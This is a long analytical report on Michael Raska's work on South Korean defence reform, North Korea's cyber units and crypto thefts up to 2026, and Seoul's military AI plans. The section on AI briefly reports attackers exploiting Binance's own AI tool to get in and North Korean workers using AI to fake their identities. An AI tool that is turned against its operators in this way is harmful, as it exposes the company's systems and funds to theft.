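# Michael Raska on AI-Enabled Military Modernization on the Korean Peninsula

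## Raska's framework and South Korea's defence reforms up to 2016

Michael Raska is an assistant professor at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore who studies military innovation, or how armed forces take up new technology and new ways of fighting. According to his RSIS profile, *Dr Michael Raska*, he wrote a book on military innovation in small states and co-edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023). Much of his early training was in Korea. According to his Routledge author page, *Michael Raska*, he took a master's degree in international relations at Yonsei University in Seoul in 2002, held a fellowship in air power there a year later, and then worked as an analyst at the Samsung Economic Research Institute.

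North and South Korea fought a war from 1950 to 1953 that ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty, and their armies still face each other across the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). In 2005 the North had about 1.2 million troops, according to The Japan Times Weekly (2005), and the United States kept 32,500 in the South. A 1953 mutual defence treaty binds the United States and South Korea. In a war, a US-led combined command would direct South Korea's forces under what is called wartime operational control (OPCON). Seoul has long planned to take over this authority, but Jina Kim (2022), in *Country Report*, noted that the United States still held it. South Korea has a "three-axis system" to counter the North's missiles: a pre-emptive strike force called Kill Chain, missile defences, and a threat of massive retaliation.

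South Korea has spent heavily on modern weapons since the 1990s. In his work on Korea, Raska asks whether the country's forces also changed how they would fight. The background to this question is the revolution in military affairs (RMA), an idea popular among American strategists after the 1991 Gulf War. According to this idea, new technology can change the nature of war only when combined with new doctrine and organisation.

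### The framework

Raska's most complete short account of his framework is a chapter in *Breakthrough on the Peninsula* (2016), by Cronin, Bechtol and colleagues, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He judges military change on three scales.

The conceptual path concerns where a force gets its ideas. Emulation means copying another military's way of war. Adaptation means adjusting existing doctrine and methods, and innovation means devising new tactics, strategies and structures. Several adaptations can add up to an innovation over time.

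Raska borrows the technological pattern from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, who distinguishes three stages that can overlap, namely speculation, experimentation and implementation. Raska lists signs that help outsiders recognise the early stages. During speculation, officers study foreign wars, publish papers on possible combat methods and set up offices for this work. During experimentation, the ministry funds new methods and units take new weapons on field exercises.

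Raska then infers the size of the organisational change from the other two scales. Speculation combined with emulation amounts to exploration. Modernization means steadily upgrading existing capabilities with imported or home-built weapons. Transformation requires a break with the past, in which new technology, doctrine and organisation are introduced together and replace the old capabilities instead of improving them.

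Raska's diagram shows the United States at transformation and South Korea short of it. He calls the South Korean pattern "modernization plus", a label he takes from Peter Dombrowski and Andrew Ross. The category is hard to pin down because the definition he quotes covers new doctrines, organisational structures and training regimes as well as new weapons. A force can therefore change much of its software (Raska's word for doctrine, organisation and operating concepts) and still count as only modernizing. To count as transformed, it must also have left its old ways behind, and Raska sets no threshold for that. His placement of South Korea is therefore a judgement, though he supports it with a fair amount of history.

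Raska does not see South Korea as unusual. His book compares it with Israel and Singapore and, according to the abstract at RSIS (2015), finds that all three followed mainly evolutionary paths. In a seminar abstract for RSIS, he attributed the differences between Israel and South Korea to how adaptable each was in strategy and operations.

### Borrowed visions

In the early 1990s South Korea's defence ministry, its armed services and a small group of Korean and American analysts followed the American RMA debate and picked out concepts for South Korea's own long-range plans. The air force was the pioneer. Its *Air Force Vision 2030*, published in 1998, set out an evolutionary phase to 2015 and a revolutionary one to 2025. The air force expected that by 2025 Korea would be unified and its military would be built around air and naval power instead of the army, neither of which has happened.

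In October 1998 the US Navy's Seventh Fleet also used Foal Eagle, an annual exercise on the peninsula, to test a new network linking land and sea forces, and the test drew attention in defence circles in both countries. At least one Korean writer thought the South Korean army relied too heavily on American ideas. *The Future War in the 21st Century* (2009), an article in a Korean military journal, traces the army's transformation project largely to American RMA theory and questions whether that theory applies everywhere.

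Raska calls the 1990s a phase of conceptual emulation, the 2000s one of technological experimentation, and the years from 2010 one of military-technological adaptation. Sharma, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation in India, summarises his earlier article, *RMA Diffusion Paths and Patterns in South Korea's Military Modernization* (2011), as describing the 1990s as a time of exploration and placing emulation and adaptation in the 2000s. By 2016 Raska had moved emulation back a decade. Because the events are the same in both versions, the phases are better treated as rough descriptions than as findings. They also overlap, since emulation continued after 2010. In June 2016 the army's chief of staff announced a committee on the army's future that would use a US Army commission as its benchmark.

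The more durable part of Raska's framework is the two pressures he sees throughout. South Korea faced external pressure from changes in American strategy and the need to work alongside American forces, and internal pressure from a wish to depend on those forces less.

### Defense Reform Plan 2020

Both pressures grew in the early 2000s. In talks during 2004 and 2005, Washington and Seoul agreed that the United States would withdraw 12,500 troops, about a third of its force, by 2008. The other 25,000 would move from 43 scattered bases to 16, in two areas south of the Han River. South Korean units would take over more tasks at the front, including control of the DMZ and fire against the North's artillery. Under a policy it called "cooperative self-reliant defence", President Roh Moo-hyun's government planned to keep the alliance but build forces that relied on it less.

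Defense Reform Plan 2020, which Defence Minister Yoon Kwang-ung announced in September 2005, was the result. Its authors drew on French reforms. They wanted to turn a large, mostly static conscript army into a smaller professional force with better weapons, and they assumed that the threat from the North would shrink by 2020 while regional dangers grew. Under the plan:

- troop numbers would fall from 690,000 to 500,000, a cut of 27 percent;
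- two field armies would merge into a single Ground Operations Command, and a new Missile Command would deal with the North's long-range artillery and ballistic missiles;
- the forces would replace between a third and a half of their major weapons, buying K2 tanks, F-15K fighters, destroyers and submarines;
- digital networks would link sensors to precision weapons, closing gaps with US forces and among South Korea's own services.

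The falling number of draft-age men would have forced some of these changes anyway. In *The Korean Defense Reform 307 Plan*, Bruce Bennett, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote that about 400,000 young men reached draft age in almost every year until around 2002, but that the figure would be just over 300,000 in 2020 and about 220,000 in 2025. Roh was also shortening army service from 26 months to 18, so technology had to make up for having fewer soldiers. In *A Brief Analysis of the Republic of Korea's Defense Reform Plan* (2006), an early RAND assessment, Bennett called the plan a good approach that faced major risks.

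Money was one of them. Raska gives the cost as 621 trillion won from 2006 to 2020, with the defence budget growing 11.1 percent a year to 2015 and 7.1 percent a year to 2020. Those figures are inconsistent, because growth at those rates from the 2005 budget of 20.8 trillion won would bring total spending to roughly 760 trillion. Jung (2008), in *S. Korean Military to Slow Down Troop Cuts*, reported growth of 9.9 percent a year to 2010, 8.8 percent to 2015 and 1 percent after that, which does total about 620 trillion. The 11.1 percent matches what Yoon requested when announcing the plan, according to DefenceTalk's *South Korean Military Reform Plans Under Way* (2005), and 7.1 percent appears in Jung's article as the assumed growth of the whole economy. Raska's account of the final plan probably includes a figure from an early request. This does not weaken his argument, because the budget also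 fell short of the lower growth rates Jung reported.

| Estimate of defence spending, 2006–2020 | Trillion won | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 2005 | 621 | Raska |
| Some defence analysts, late 2008 | 511 | Jung |
| Ministry review, 2009 | 599 | Jung (2010), in *S. Korea should be more self-reliant for command change in 2015* |
| Bennett, mid-2010 | 540 | Jung |
| Sum of the annual budgets | about 523 | South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) |

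The last row adds up the main budget for each year. It uses 35.7 trillion won for 2014 because the 37.7 trillion in the white paper's main column does not match the growth rate printed beside it. The shortfall is about 98 trillion won, or 16 percent of the plan. Budgets grew by about 6 percent a year on average, which is high by most countries' standards but well below what the planners needed in the early years.

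The planners had assumed the economy would grow 7.1 percent a year, but growth was about 4 percent in the first two years. Funding problems continued after that slowdown. Kyoung-Gon Kim (2021), in *Korean Defense Reform 2.0 after COVID-19*, found that the reform had rarely received the money it required in any year, and his statistical analysis linked defence spending to the national debt and the size of the state budget. The shortfall affected equipment disproportionately. By Bennett's figures, the 2011 budget was about 5 trillion won below target, and weapons purchases and research accounted for 3.3 trillion of that gap.

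By 2008 South Korea had about 650,000 troops, some 40,000 fewer than in 2005. That year the ministry decided to slow the troop cuts and acquire new weapons before letting more soldiers go. It also reduced its planned order of K2 tanks from about 600 to 400. By 2009 the troop goal for 2020 had risen to 517,000, and the ministry planned to keep 38 army divisions instead of the 28 it had planned earlier. Bennett explains the change by noting that officials had begun to prepare for a North Korean collapse, and that occupying and calming a country takes large numbers of people whom better sensors cannot replace.

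The 2009 revision also changed the purpose of the weapons. North Korea had first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, after the original plan came out, and The Korea Times (2008) pointed out that the plan had left out the purchases South Korea would need to take over OPCON. Raska describes the revised priorities as surveillance, precision strike, interception and force protection, mainly so that South Korea could hit nuclear and missile sites before the North launched. These priorities later developed into the three-axis system.

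### The attacks of 2010 and Defense Reform 307

On 26 March 2010 a North Korean submarine torpedoed the South Korean corvette *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. On 23 November North Korean artillery and rockets shelled Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea border. Raska reads both attacks as evidence of poor combat readiness. Bennett says more bluntly that the command structure was unprepared for either attack and "functioned very poorly". South Korea had modern ships and guns within reach but no quick way to decide to use them, which makes the 2010 attacks the best single piece of evidence for Raska's complaint about software.

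Raska is slightly wrong to say that both crises led Seoul to ask for a delay in the OPCON transfer until December 2015. Jung reported the agreement in June 2010, five months before the shelling of Yeonpyeong, so only the sinking of the *Cheonan* can have played a part. Jung also gives a more basic reason for the delay, which is that the two militaries doubted South Korea would have enough intelligence and surveillance capability of its own by the original date of April 2012. The transfer was later delayed beyond 2015 as well.

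President Lee Myung-bak ordered a review of the country's defences, which produced 71 recommendations, and in March 2011 the ministry announced Defense Reform 307, named after 7 March, the day Lee approved it. Its central idea was "proactive deterrence", which meant that South Korean forces would answer an attack at once with focused and proportionate retaliation. Earlier policy had relied on making an attack fail. The minister told forward units to act first and report afterwards. The ministry also placed the service chiefs directly under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which created one chain of command instead of two, and set up a new command for the north-western islands. The marines, who were to lose 4,000 people under the 2005 plan, gained 2,000 in a single year.

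This changed doctrine and organisation as well as equipment, which is some evidence against the claim that only the hardware changed. In 2013 the allies included the same approach in a joint plan for responding to provocations, and they added a "tailored deterrence" strategy against nuclear threats, which according to press reports includes options for pre-emptive strikes. Bennett nevertheless found large gaps in the 2011 reform. It did not restore the lost money, and the ministry had published no target for the number and type of divisions, fighter wings or ships in 2020. He calculated that longer conscription could leave the forces at about 575,000 that year, while officials still spoke vaguely of 500,000.

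### Hardware ahead of software

Looking back from 2016, Raska concludes that South Korean forces had not matched their new technology with the organisation and concepts to use it in new ways. He traces the debates in Seoul to five questions that governments kept reopening:

1. How should planners balance present needs against North Korea with future regional threats?
2. How can they secure steady funding for reform?
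3. How can they streamline the forces without making them less ready?
4. When should Seoul take over OPCON, if the change must not weaken deterrence?
5. What form should the alliance with the United States take in the long run?

He explains the lack of answers by three constraints, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for limited operational adaptability. South Korea had spent decades preparing a fixed defence of the DMZ with American help, and its troops had gained no serious combat experience since the Vietnam War. Raska reports continuing difficulty in building a shared picture of the battlefield, coordinating intelligence and getting new systems to work together. The command failures of 2010 also suggest limited adaptability.

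The next constraint Raska identifies is short-term defence management. He describes a political class split between advocates of engagement with the North and advocates of a harder line, so that assumptions about the threat changed with the government and with each new crisis. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* similarly attributes the 2006 plan's lack of momentum to its completion less than a year and a half before the government's term ended. But the law encourages continuity. As Jina Kim explains, an act of 2006 obliges the defence minister to draw up a reform plan every five years and report to parliament annually, and successive governments have amended the programme without abandoning it. On this evidence, the reforms kept a fairly steady direction but lacked steady funding.

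The remaining constraint is a hierarchical culture marked by rivalry between the services. The army opposed a larger marine corps because it feared losing personnel. Navy and air force officers distrusted the 2011 reform's stronger Joint Chiefs chairman because chairmen had almost always come from the army. Raska also attributes part of the rigidity to Confucian values and even to the Korean language, with its formality and respect for seniority. This is the weakest argument in the chapter, because he offers no comparison that would separate culture from other causes. He also admits he is puzzled that the same society transformed its economy through information technology in those years. The army had an ordinary reason to resist reform, since most of the posts and divisions to be cut were its own.

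Raska recommends that South Korea make its planning more adaptable, get better at spotting and responding to military innovation elsewhere, and, over the long term, change its strategic culture. He also stresses what he calls defence management capacity, which includes educated personnel, good research institutions and a capable arms industry. Without these, he warns, South Korea would struggle to benefit from the Third Offset, the Pentagon's effort at the time to preserve American superiority through new technology and operating concepts.

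### Other readings of the same build-up

Moon and Paek view South Korea's progress more favourably than Raska does. In *Defense Innovation and Industrialization in South Korea*, they credit the arms industry with "remarkable progress in RMA-related areas", chiefly command, communications and surveillance, and describe how it went from assembling foreign designs to adapting them and making its own. This conflicts with Raska's view less than it seems to, because their evidence is about what South Korea could build, and he never denied that the hardware improved. But their evidence does weaken any suggestion that South Korea merely copied.

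The industry may also help explain the imbalance. John Feffer, in the Korea Economic Institute's *Ploughshares into Swords*, observes that successive governments justified military spending and local production as good for the economy. A government with that motive has a reason to buy Korean tanks even if the army has not worked out a new way to use them. Raska treats the industrial base mostly as a resource for reform and says little about how it influenced what Seoul bought.

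Missing funds may explain part of what Raska attributes to culture and organisation. Weapons and research bore the largest share of the 2011 budget shortfall, so the hardware programme was behind plan, though it could still have been ahead of doctrine. His chapter mentions the financial strain but does not try to separate its effects from those of culture and organisation.

The most serious challenge comes from Bowers and Hiim (2021), who argue in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* that the build-up is a deliberate strategy for coping with a nuclear North Korea and with possible abandonment by the United States. In their account, Seoul wants to be able to threaten the North's nuclear forces and leadership with conventional weapons and, as they write in War on the Rocks, to do so independently of the United States. If they are right, the missiles and surveillance aircraft are part of a new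 idea of how to fight, and "modernization plus" understates the change.

The timing reduces the conflict between the two accounts. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) dated the strategy back almost a decade, which puts its start near the end of the period Raska covered. Spending on it was also still small. In the ministry's budget plan for 2016 to 2020, as Army Recognition reported, Kill Chain and missile defence together received about $8 billion out of $215 billion, or just under 4 percent, although other purchases such as fighter aircraft could serve the same strategy. Two-thirds of the total, $143 billion, went on maintaining the troops.

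## North Korea's cyber forces, from their origins in the 1990s to 2026

North Korea could not afford to match the ships, fighters and missiles that the South bought after 1990. In *South Korea's Security Predicaments* (2013), an RSIS commentary, Raska argued that the North relied instead on "asymmetric negation", meaning ways to counter better-equipped South Korean and American forces without fighting on their terms. He listed cyber attacks there as just one threat, alongside artillery, missiles and infiltrators. He later devoted a full study to cyber attacks, *North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies*, published in the journal *SIRIUS* in 2020.

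Raska warns at the start of that study that researchers depend on reports from security companies, statements by the American and South Korean governments, a few defectors with partial knowledge, and North Korea's own media. He lists political bias, outdated data and intelligence blind spots among the risks. *North Korea's Cyber Operations*, an earlier report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the existing research as fragmented and found no standard work on the subject. 38 North's *North Korea's Cyber Capabilities* (2014) noted that the regime regularly parades its missiles, which is partly why they are easier to study than its cyber forces.

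The number of hackers is uncertain. Raska quotes the South Korean defence ministry's 2014 figure of about 6,000 cyber troops. According to Haggard, that was double what defectors had suggested to Al Jazeera in 2011. He also cites a South Korean lawmaker's 2013 claim of 4,200 in China alone. The force may have grown quickly, or the sources may have counted different people.

### Units for spying, theft and war

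In the mid-1990s North Korean officers studied Chinese ideas about electronic and information warfare, as well as American operations in the Gulf War and NATO operations in the Balkans. In 1995 Kim Jong Il, then the country's leader, ordered the General Staff to develop information warfare capabilities. The army set up Unit 121 in September 1998, with between 500 and 1,000 members at first, according to two defectors. Most came from the country's best technical colleges. As late as 2009, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the North's cyber capabilities were years from being a serious threat.

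In the same year North Korea merged several party and army intelligence organisations into the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), which became its main foreign intelligence service. The RGB absorbed Unit 121, enlarged it to about 3,000 people and raised its status, and it became known as Bureau 121. Raska describes four main cyber components:

- Bureau 121, the largest, spies on foreign governments, armed forces and media and attacks infrastructure.
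- Lab 110 develops software for those attacks, though outsiders do not know exactly how it works with Bureau 121.
- Unit 180, reportedly formed in 2013 with about 500 people from Bureau 121, steals from banks and other financial institutions.
- Unit 91 first spied on South Korea and from 2014–15 turned to foreign technology for nuclear weapons and long-range missiles.

The General Staff kept separate units to support conventional war. Three of them, numbered 31, 32 and 56, write malware, military software and command-and-control software. Other bureaus handle electronic and psychological warfare. In a war, their main job would be to disrupt American and South Korean command networks while missiles, drones and special forces attacked. In 2016 the General Staff also created a department for command and communications. Raska thinks it was meant partly to protect missile launches from a reported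 American programme to disable them before lift-off.

The organization of these units is uncertain. In *Cyberwars on the Korean Peninsula*, a 2014 Al Jazeera article reproduced by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, Raska named a "Unit 110" as the leader in cyber espionage and placed it under the General Staff's reconnaissance bureau. He later wrote that a 2009 merger had absorbed that bureau into the RGB. Security companies add to the confusion by grouping attacks according to the attackers' tools and habits. Some use the name "Lazarus Group" for nearly all North Korean activity, while others separate out groups such as Kimsuky, which spies, and APT38, which steals. The American criminal complaint of 2018 is firmer evidence for at least one unit, because it ties a named man, Park Jin Hyok, to Lab 110 and to several major attacks.

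### Disruption, espionage and theft

Raska divides North Korea's cyber operations into three phases. In the first, from 2009 to 2011, the hackers mostly disrupted South Korean and American websites and left political messages. In July 2009 they overloaded 17 government sites in the two countries, and in March 2011 they did the same to about 40 South Korean media, financial and infrastructure sites.

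He describes 2012 to 2015 as a period of espionage against government offices, defence contractors, universities and defectors. One campaign, which the security company Kaspersky discovered in September 2013, targeted South Korean think tanks and industries.

From 2016 to 2018 the hackers increasingly went after money. In February 2016 they tried to transfer $951 million out of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million. A United Nations panel later counted at least five successful attacks on Asian cryptocurrency exchanges between January 2017 and September 2018, with losses of $571 million. Most of that may have come from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange that lost about $530 million in January 2018. South Korean intelligence suspected Unit 180 of that theft.

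The phases describe a change of emphasis, and several of the best-known attacks don't fit them. Raska calls the attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed most of the company's computers, the high point of the first phase, but it happened in November 2014. The hackers wanted to stop the release of a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father as leader. An attack that disabled 32,000 computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters came in March 2013, in the middle of the espionage years. The most damaging known act of espionage came in 2016, when hackers stole 235 gigabytes of documents, including allied plans for war with the North, from South Korea's defence data centre. Raska's text puts the Bangladesh theft in 2014, though his timeline gives the correct date.

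He attributes the turn to theft mainly to financial sanctions, which the UN and the United States tightened in waves from 2016. That fits the timing of the thefts. But if the defector who described Unit 180 was right about its founding date, the regime had been preparing for bank theft since 2013. Harsher sanctions would then have expanded an existing operation.

Raska does not apply the scale of emulation, adaptation and innovation that he uses for South Korea to these forces. By his definitions, North Korea's borrowing of Chinese concepts was emulation, and its later adjustments were adaptation. Its use of military intelligence officers to rob banks and exchanges, with a unit set up for the purpose, looks more like innovation because it changed the concept, the organisation and the tools together. Raska says South Korea did not manage this with far more money.

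### Striking abroad from a closed network

Raska stresses the asymmetry in vulnerability more than any other feature of this campaign. North Korea can attack networks all over the world, but few of its own systems connect to the internet, so a country retaliating in kind would find few targets. All its international traffic passes through two companies, one Chinese and one Russian. Many of its hackers live abroad, in China, Russia, Southeast Asia and elsewhere, so attacks often come from outside North Korean territory. South Korea is more vulnerable because it relies far more on the internet. Haggard put its internet penetration at almost 85 percent in 2013.

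But the North's isolation is also a weakness. The Korea Economic Institute's *North Korea's Cyber Warfare and Challenges for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, a paper Raska cites, describes the country as critically dependent on outside resources. Its hackers need networks and places to live abroad, which gives China and Russia leverage over them, although *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* (2022), another of Raska's RSIS commentaries, notes that both governments deny sheltering them. Stolen cryptocurrency adds to the North's dependence because it is of little use until someone outside the country exchanges it for ordinary money.

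### "Weapons of mass effectiveness"

Raska calls these operations "weapons of mass effectiveness". The phrase appears in his June 2013 RSIS commentary, *Information Warfare 3.0*, which makes a general forecast about information warfare and does not mention North Korea. He expected future conflicts to combine cyber attacks, espionage, propaganda and electronic warfare. Two months earlier, his commentary on South Korea had described the North's search for cheap ways around allied strength. By April 2014, in the Al Jazeera article, he had combined the two ideas.

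Raska made the fullest version of this argument in 2020, when he wrote that cyber operations and nuclear weapons now formed a single political strategy to make the United States and other countries accept Kim Jong Un's terms for North Korea's sovereignty and security. He used the phrase in the subtitle of a book chapter, *North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies and Operations* (2022), and repeated the claim in his commentary that December.

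The sceptics he cites reply that no government has backed down or changed course because of a North Korean cyber attack. They add that the attacks have brought the regime no substantial political, military or financial gains towards its main goals, and cannot weaken American retaliatory forces enough to guarantee the regime's survival.

The sceptics have the better case on coercion. Raska's timeline lists no government that changed its policy. The closest example to a success is the British broadcaster Channel 4, which hackers attacked in 2014. It later cancelled a planned drama about a nuclear scientist kidnapped by North Korea, but this sequence does not prove that the attack caused the cancellation. Nothing on the timeline comes close to Raska's worst case, an "existential" attack that makes a government lose control of its country. The evidence of intent is also thin. Kim reportedly called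 cyber warfare, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, an "all-purpose sword", but the quotation is second-hand and comes from the South Korean side, since CNAS (2020) attributes it to Nam Jae-joon, a former head of South Korean intelligence.

By late 2022 Raska had narrowed his claims. In *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* he accepted that North Korea was limited in using cyberspace for political coercion, compared with the United States, China and Russia. He also cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, which ranked it in the third tier of cyber powers. He still argued that the North could use its hackers to offset military weakness, obtain foreign technology and evade sanctions. One example was Bureau 325, a unit reportedly created in January 2021 to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. This narrower position is much easier to support,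 particularly on sanctions, because the sums involved have grown so much since the sceptics wrote.

### The thefts of 2025 and 2026

South Korean intelligence estimated in December 2022 that North Korean hackers had stolen $1.2 billion in virtual assets since 2017, more than half of it in 2022. In 2025 they stole a record $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026), including $1.46 billion from a single exchange, Bybit in Dubai. In October 2026 they stole more than $6.3 billion, about three times the 2025 total, within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as ABC News reported in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

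| Target | Date | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh's central bank | February 2016 | $81 million | Raska |
| Coincheck | January 2018 | $530 million | Raska |
| KuCoin | 2020 | $275 million, of which the exchange recovered $204 million | RSIS |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.46 billion | Fortune |
| KelpDAO | April 2026 | nearly $300 million | Greig |
| Bitget | October 2026 | more than $387 million | Greig |
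| Binance | October 2026 | more than $6.3 billion | Greig |

The FBI dates the Binance theft to about 29 October and blamed North Korea two days later, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI linked the attack to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor, which it also blames for the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts. In the Bitget case, the company itself accused North Korea. North Korea has always denied involvement in hacking.

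*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026, and almost 90 percent of all losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. The average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million. If the $13 billion includes the Binance theft, that theft accounts for nearly half of it, so the trend depends heavily on a few very large attacks.

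These figures are the victims' losses, and the regime's income is smaller. Investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion of the Binance money by 2 November. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds almost immediately to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Outsiders do not know how much reaches Pyongyang. About $3.3 billion remained unfrozen, more than the hackers stole in all of 2025, and US officials say such money pays for weapons. The sceptics' claim that hacking brings no substantial financial gain no longer looks right, though their point about coercion still holds.

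In his December 2022 commentary, Raska predicted that North Korean units would work more with foreign hackers. His example was a reported joint operation with a Russian group against companies doing COVID-19 research, but he dated it to 2019, which is too early for research on that disease. By Barnhart's description, the important foreign partners in the 2026 thefts were criminals who moved the money.

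### What AI has added

North Korea's clearest documented use of AI in its cyber operations is to disguise remote workers. Fortune (2025) reported that North Koreans took IT jobs at cryptocurrency companies and used AI to pretend they were working from another country, such as the United States. Some then used their access to inside information to cause large breaches. The scheme depends on employers trusting remote workers, and AI makes the false identities easier to maintain.

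AI's role in the Binance theft is disputed. According to the company's account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, the attackers got into its computers with the help of a fake job interview and one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considered the use of that tool the only new element and thought the other steps needed no AI. The hackers laundered the money by moving it to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reported that Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, said this was probably automation under human supervision and not the work of an AI agent.

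Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, broadly disagrees with this. He said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). But he was talking about hacking in general, and he has an interest in how people explain the failure. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon, but that is a forecast about later attacks. On the details published so far, Segal's reading fits the Binance case best. The hackers had already stolen on a very large scale through patience and deception, and their victim's AI tool gave them one more way in.

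### Defending South Korea and the alliance

Raska's advice is mostly military. South Korea's 2011 cyber plan called for new laws, a joint doctrine, a Cyber Command and an early-warning system. Raska wanted Seoul to go further by building cyber operations into its military posture and doctrine and planning them jointly with American forces. The two countries were already developing AI-based defences together, but he concluded that, as with the rest of the reforms, new technology had not changed how the forces were organised or how they thought about war. In 2014 he also recommended sending more outside news into North Korea, because he believed the regime feared losing control of information most.

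In his 2022 commentary, he wrote that American and South Korean officials had met regularly on cyber policy since 2012, but the allies had not clarified how they would respond to a destructive cyber attack or what each would owe the other. They also had not settled whether such an attack would count as an "armed attack" under the 1953 defence treaty. If it did, the American military could become involved, and with it US wartime command of South Korean forces.

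That question matters for an attack on a power grid or a command network but has little bearing on theft. North Korea has had most success with theft, and most of the targets are private companies outside South Korea. After the Binance attack, the defenders were the FBI, the Secret Service, American tax investigators and the cryptocurrency industry. They froze nearly half the money, but several trading platforms said they had no way to block the rest.

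## South Korea's turn to AI, unmanned systems and arms exports, 2019 to 2026

Raska expects AI to change warfare more than earlier waves of military technology did. In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, he divides the history of those waves into five stages, beginning in the early 1980s, when Soviet strategists first described a coming revolution in military affairs. American planners adapted the idea in the early 1990s, and enthusiasm for the technology peaked later that decade. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon tried to act on the idea under the name "defence transformation". From 2005, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, critics increasingly doubted the whole project. Raska suggests that AI has brought a sixth stage since the mid-2010s.

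In Raska's view, the earlier stages delivered less than their supporters promised because their ambitions exceeded what technology, organisation and budgets could support. Armed forces mostly added digital technology to the weapons they already had. He wrote for RSIS (2022) that cyber capabilities in those years "augmented, but did not alter, the use of force".

He thinks AI differs partly because the United States now faces a rival, China, that can carry out its own AI-driven revolution, which makes both countries hurry. Commercial companies also develop much of the technology before armed forces adapt it, so smaller countries can obtain it. AI also affects people's role in combat, since algorithms may shape commanders' decisions and autonomous weapons may take over some of the fighting.

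These are good reasons to expect military AI to spread quickly, but they don't show that armies will fight differently once they have it. Several of the obstacles Raska lists would have been familiar in the 1990s, such as connecting the sensors, command systems and weapons of air, land, sea and cyber forces in real time, which many forces still find hard. The new obstacles are that algorithms must handle unfamiliar tactics, commanders must be able to trust them where a mistake could be fatal, and an enemy can feed them false data.

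Raska concludes that success will depend less on the technology than on steady funding, expertise and institutions that can adapt. In RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), he and Richard Bitzinger gave a similar list, with "top-down commitment" in place of adaptable institutions. By August 2025 he had shifted the emphasis, writing in RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025) that innovation in drone warfare spreads through networks of creative practitioners rather than through directives from above. The two views are compatible if leaders accept risk and leave units free to experiment, as he recommends for Singapore. This would be hard for South Korea, whose forces he described in 2016 as hierarchical.

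Raska says very little about South Korea and AI in these works. He mentions the country once in the AI wave chapter, with Singapore and Israel, as an example of the "advanced small states and middle powers" whose defence plans reflect the spread of AI-enabled sensors and autonomous weapons. He adds that such countries can develop niche technologies that help their defence, economy and international standing, which is his only comment there on the Korean defence industry. He discusses manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which crewed units and unmanned vehicles operate as one force, only in general terms, and his paper with Bitzinger takes its examples from Australia and Japan. In *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, Raska and Bitzinger left the chapter on Japan and South Korea to Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi. Any assessment of South Korea's AI programme in Raska's terms is therefore an inference from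 his general argument and his older studies of Korea.

### From Army TIGER to Defence Innovation 4.0

The South Korean army moved first, opening an AI research centre inside its Training and Doctrine Command in 2019. In 2020 it announced Army TIGER 4.0, a plan to rebuild the ground forces around AI, digital networks and cooperation between crewed and unmanned units. Frequent changes of army chief slowed the work. In the first half of 2023, the army had 50 AI specialists at its headquarters and doctrine command, and the air force had about 30 people working on AI.

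President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in 2022, extended the effort to all the services in a programme called Defence Innovation 4.0. The defence ministry planned to introduce AI in three stages:

- Recognition: software identifies objects for surveillance and early warning. One project picks out ships from coastal surveillance data, and another guards munitions depots and airfields.
- Judgement: partly autonomous tanks, ships, fighters and drone swarms work alongside crewed units.
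- Decision: fully autonomous combat systems and AI staff officers join a command network that covers every service.

The programme's "Kill Web" belongs mostly to the last stage. A kill chain is a fixed sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, so one failed step can stop the attack. A kill web connects many sensors and weapons in a network, so one service's missile can hit a target found by another service's drone, and software suggests the best weapon to use. Raska describes a similar idea in his AI wave chapter, where air forces use "combat clouds" to match targets with weapons in the air, on the surface or underwater. A Korean version would require the services to share data and authority, but their rivalry was one of his main complaints in 2016.

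When Yoon's programme began, nearly all of South Korea's military AI was at the recognition stage. The forces had gone somewhat further by early 2026, according to *South Korean Military-AI Integration* by Choi (2026), a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state-funded institute under the defence ministry. Choi reports that AI now examines surveillance camera footage for some front-line units, including the 22nd Infantry Division. The army has also upgraded its tactical command system to prepare for manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T). Most of the more ambitious systems are still in development.

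| System | Developer | Intended use | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI command and intelligence system | LIG Nex1 | Analyse reconnaissance in real time and issue commands | 2027 |
| "AI Staff Officer" | Defence ministry | Support military staff work | 2028 |
| Upgraded allied command system | Hanwha Systems | Analyse the battlefield and support decisions | 2029 |
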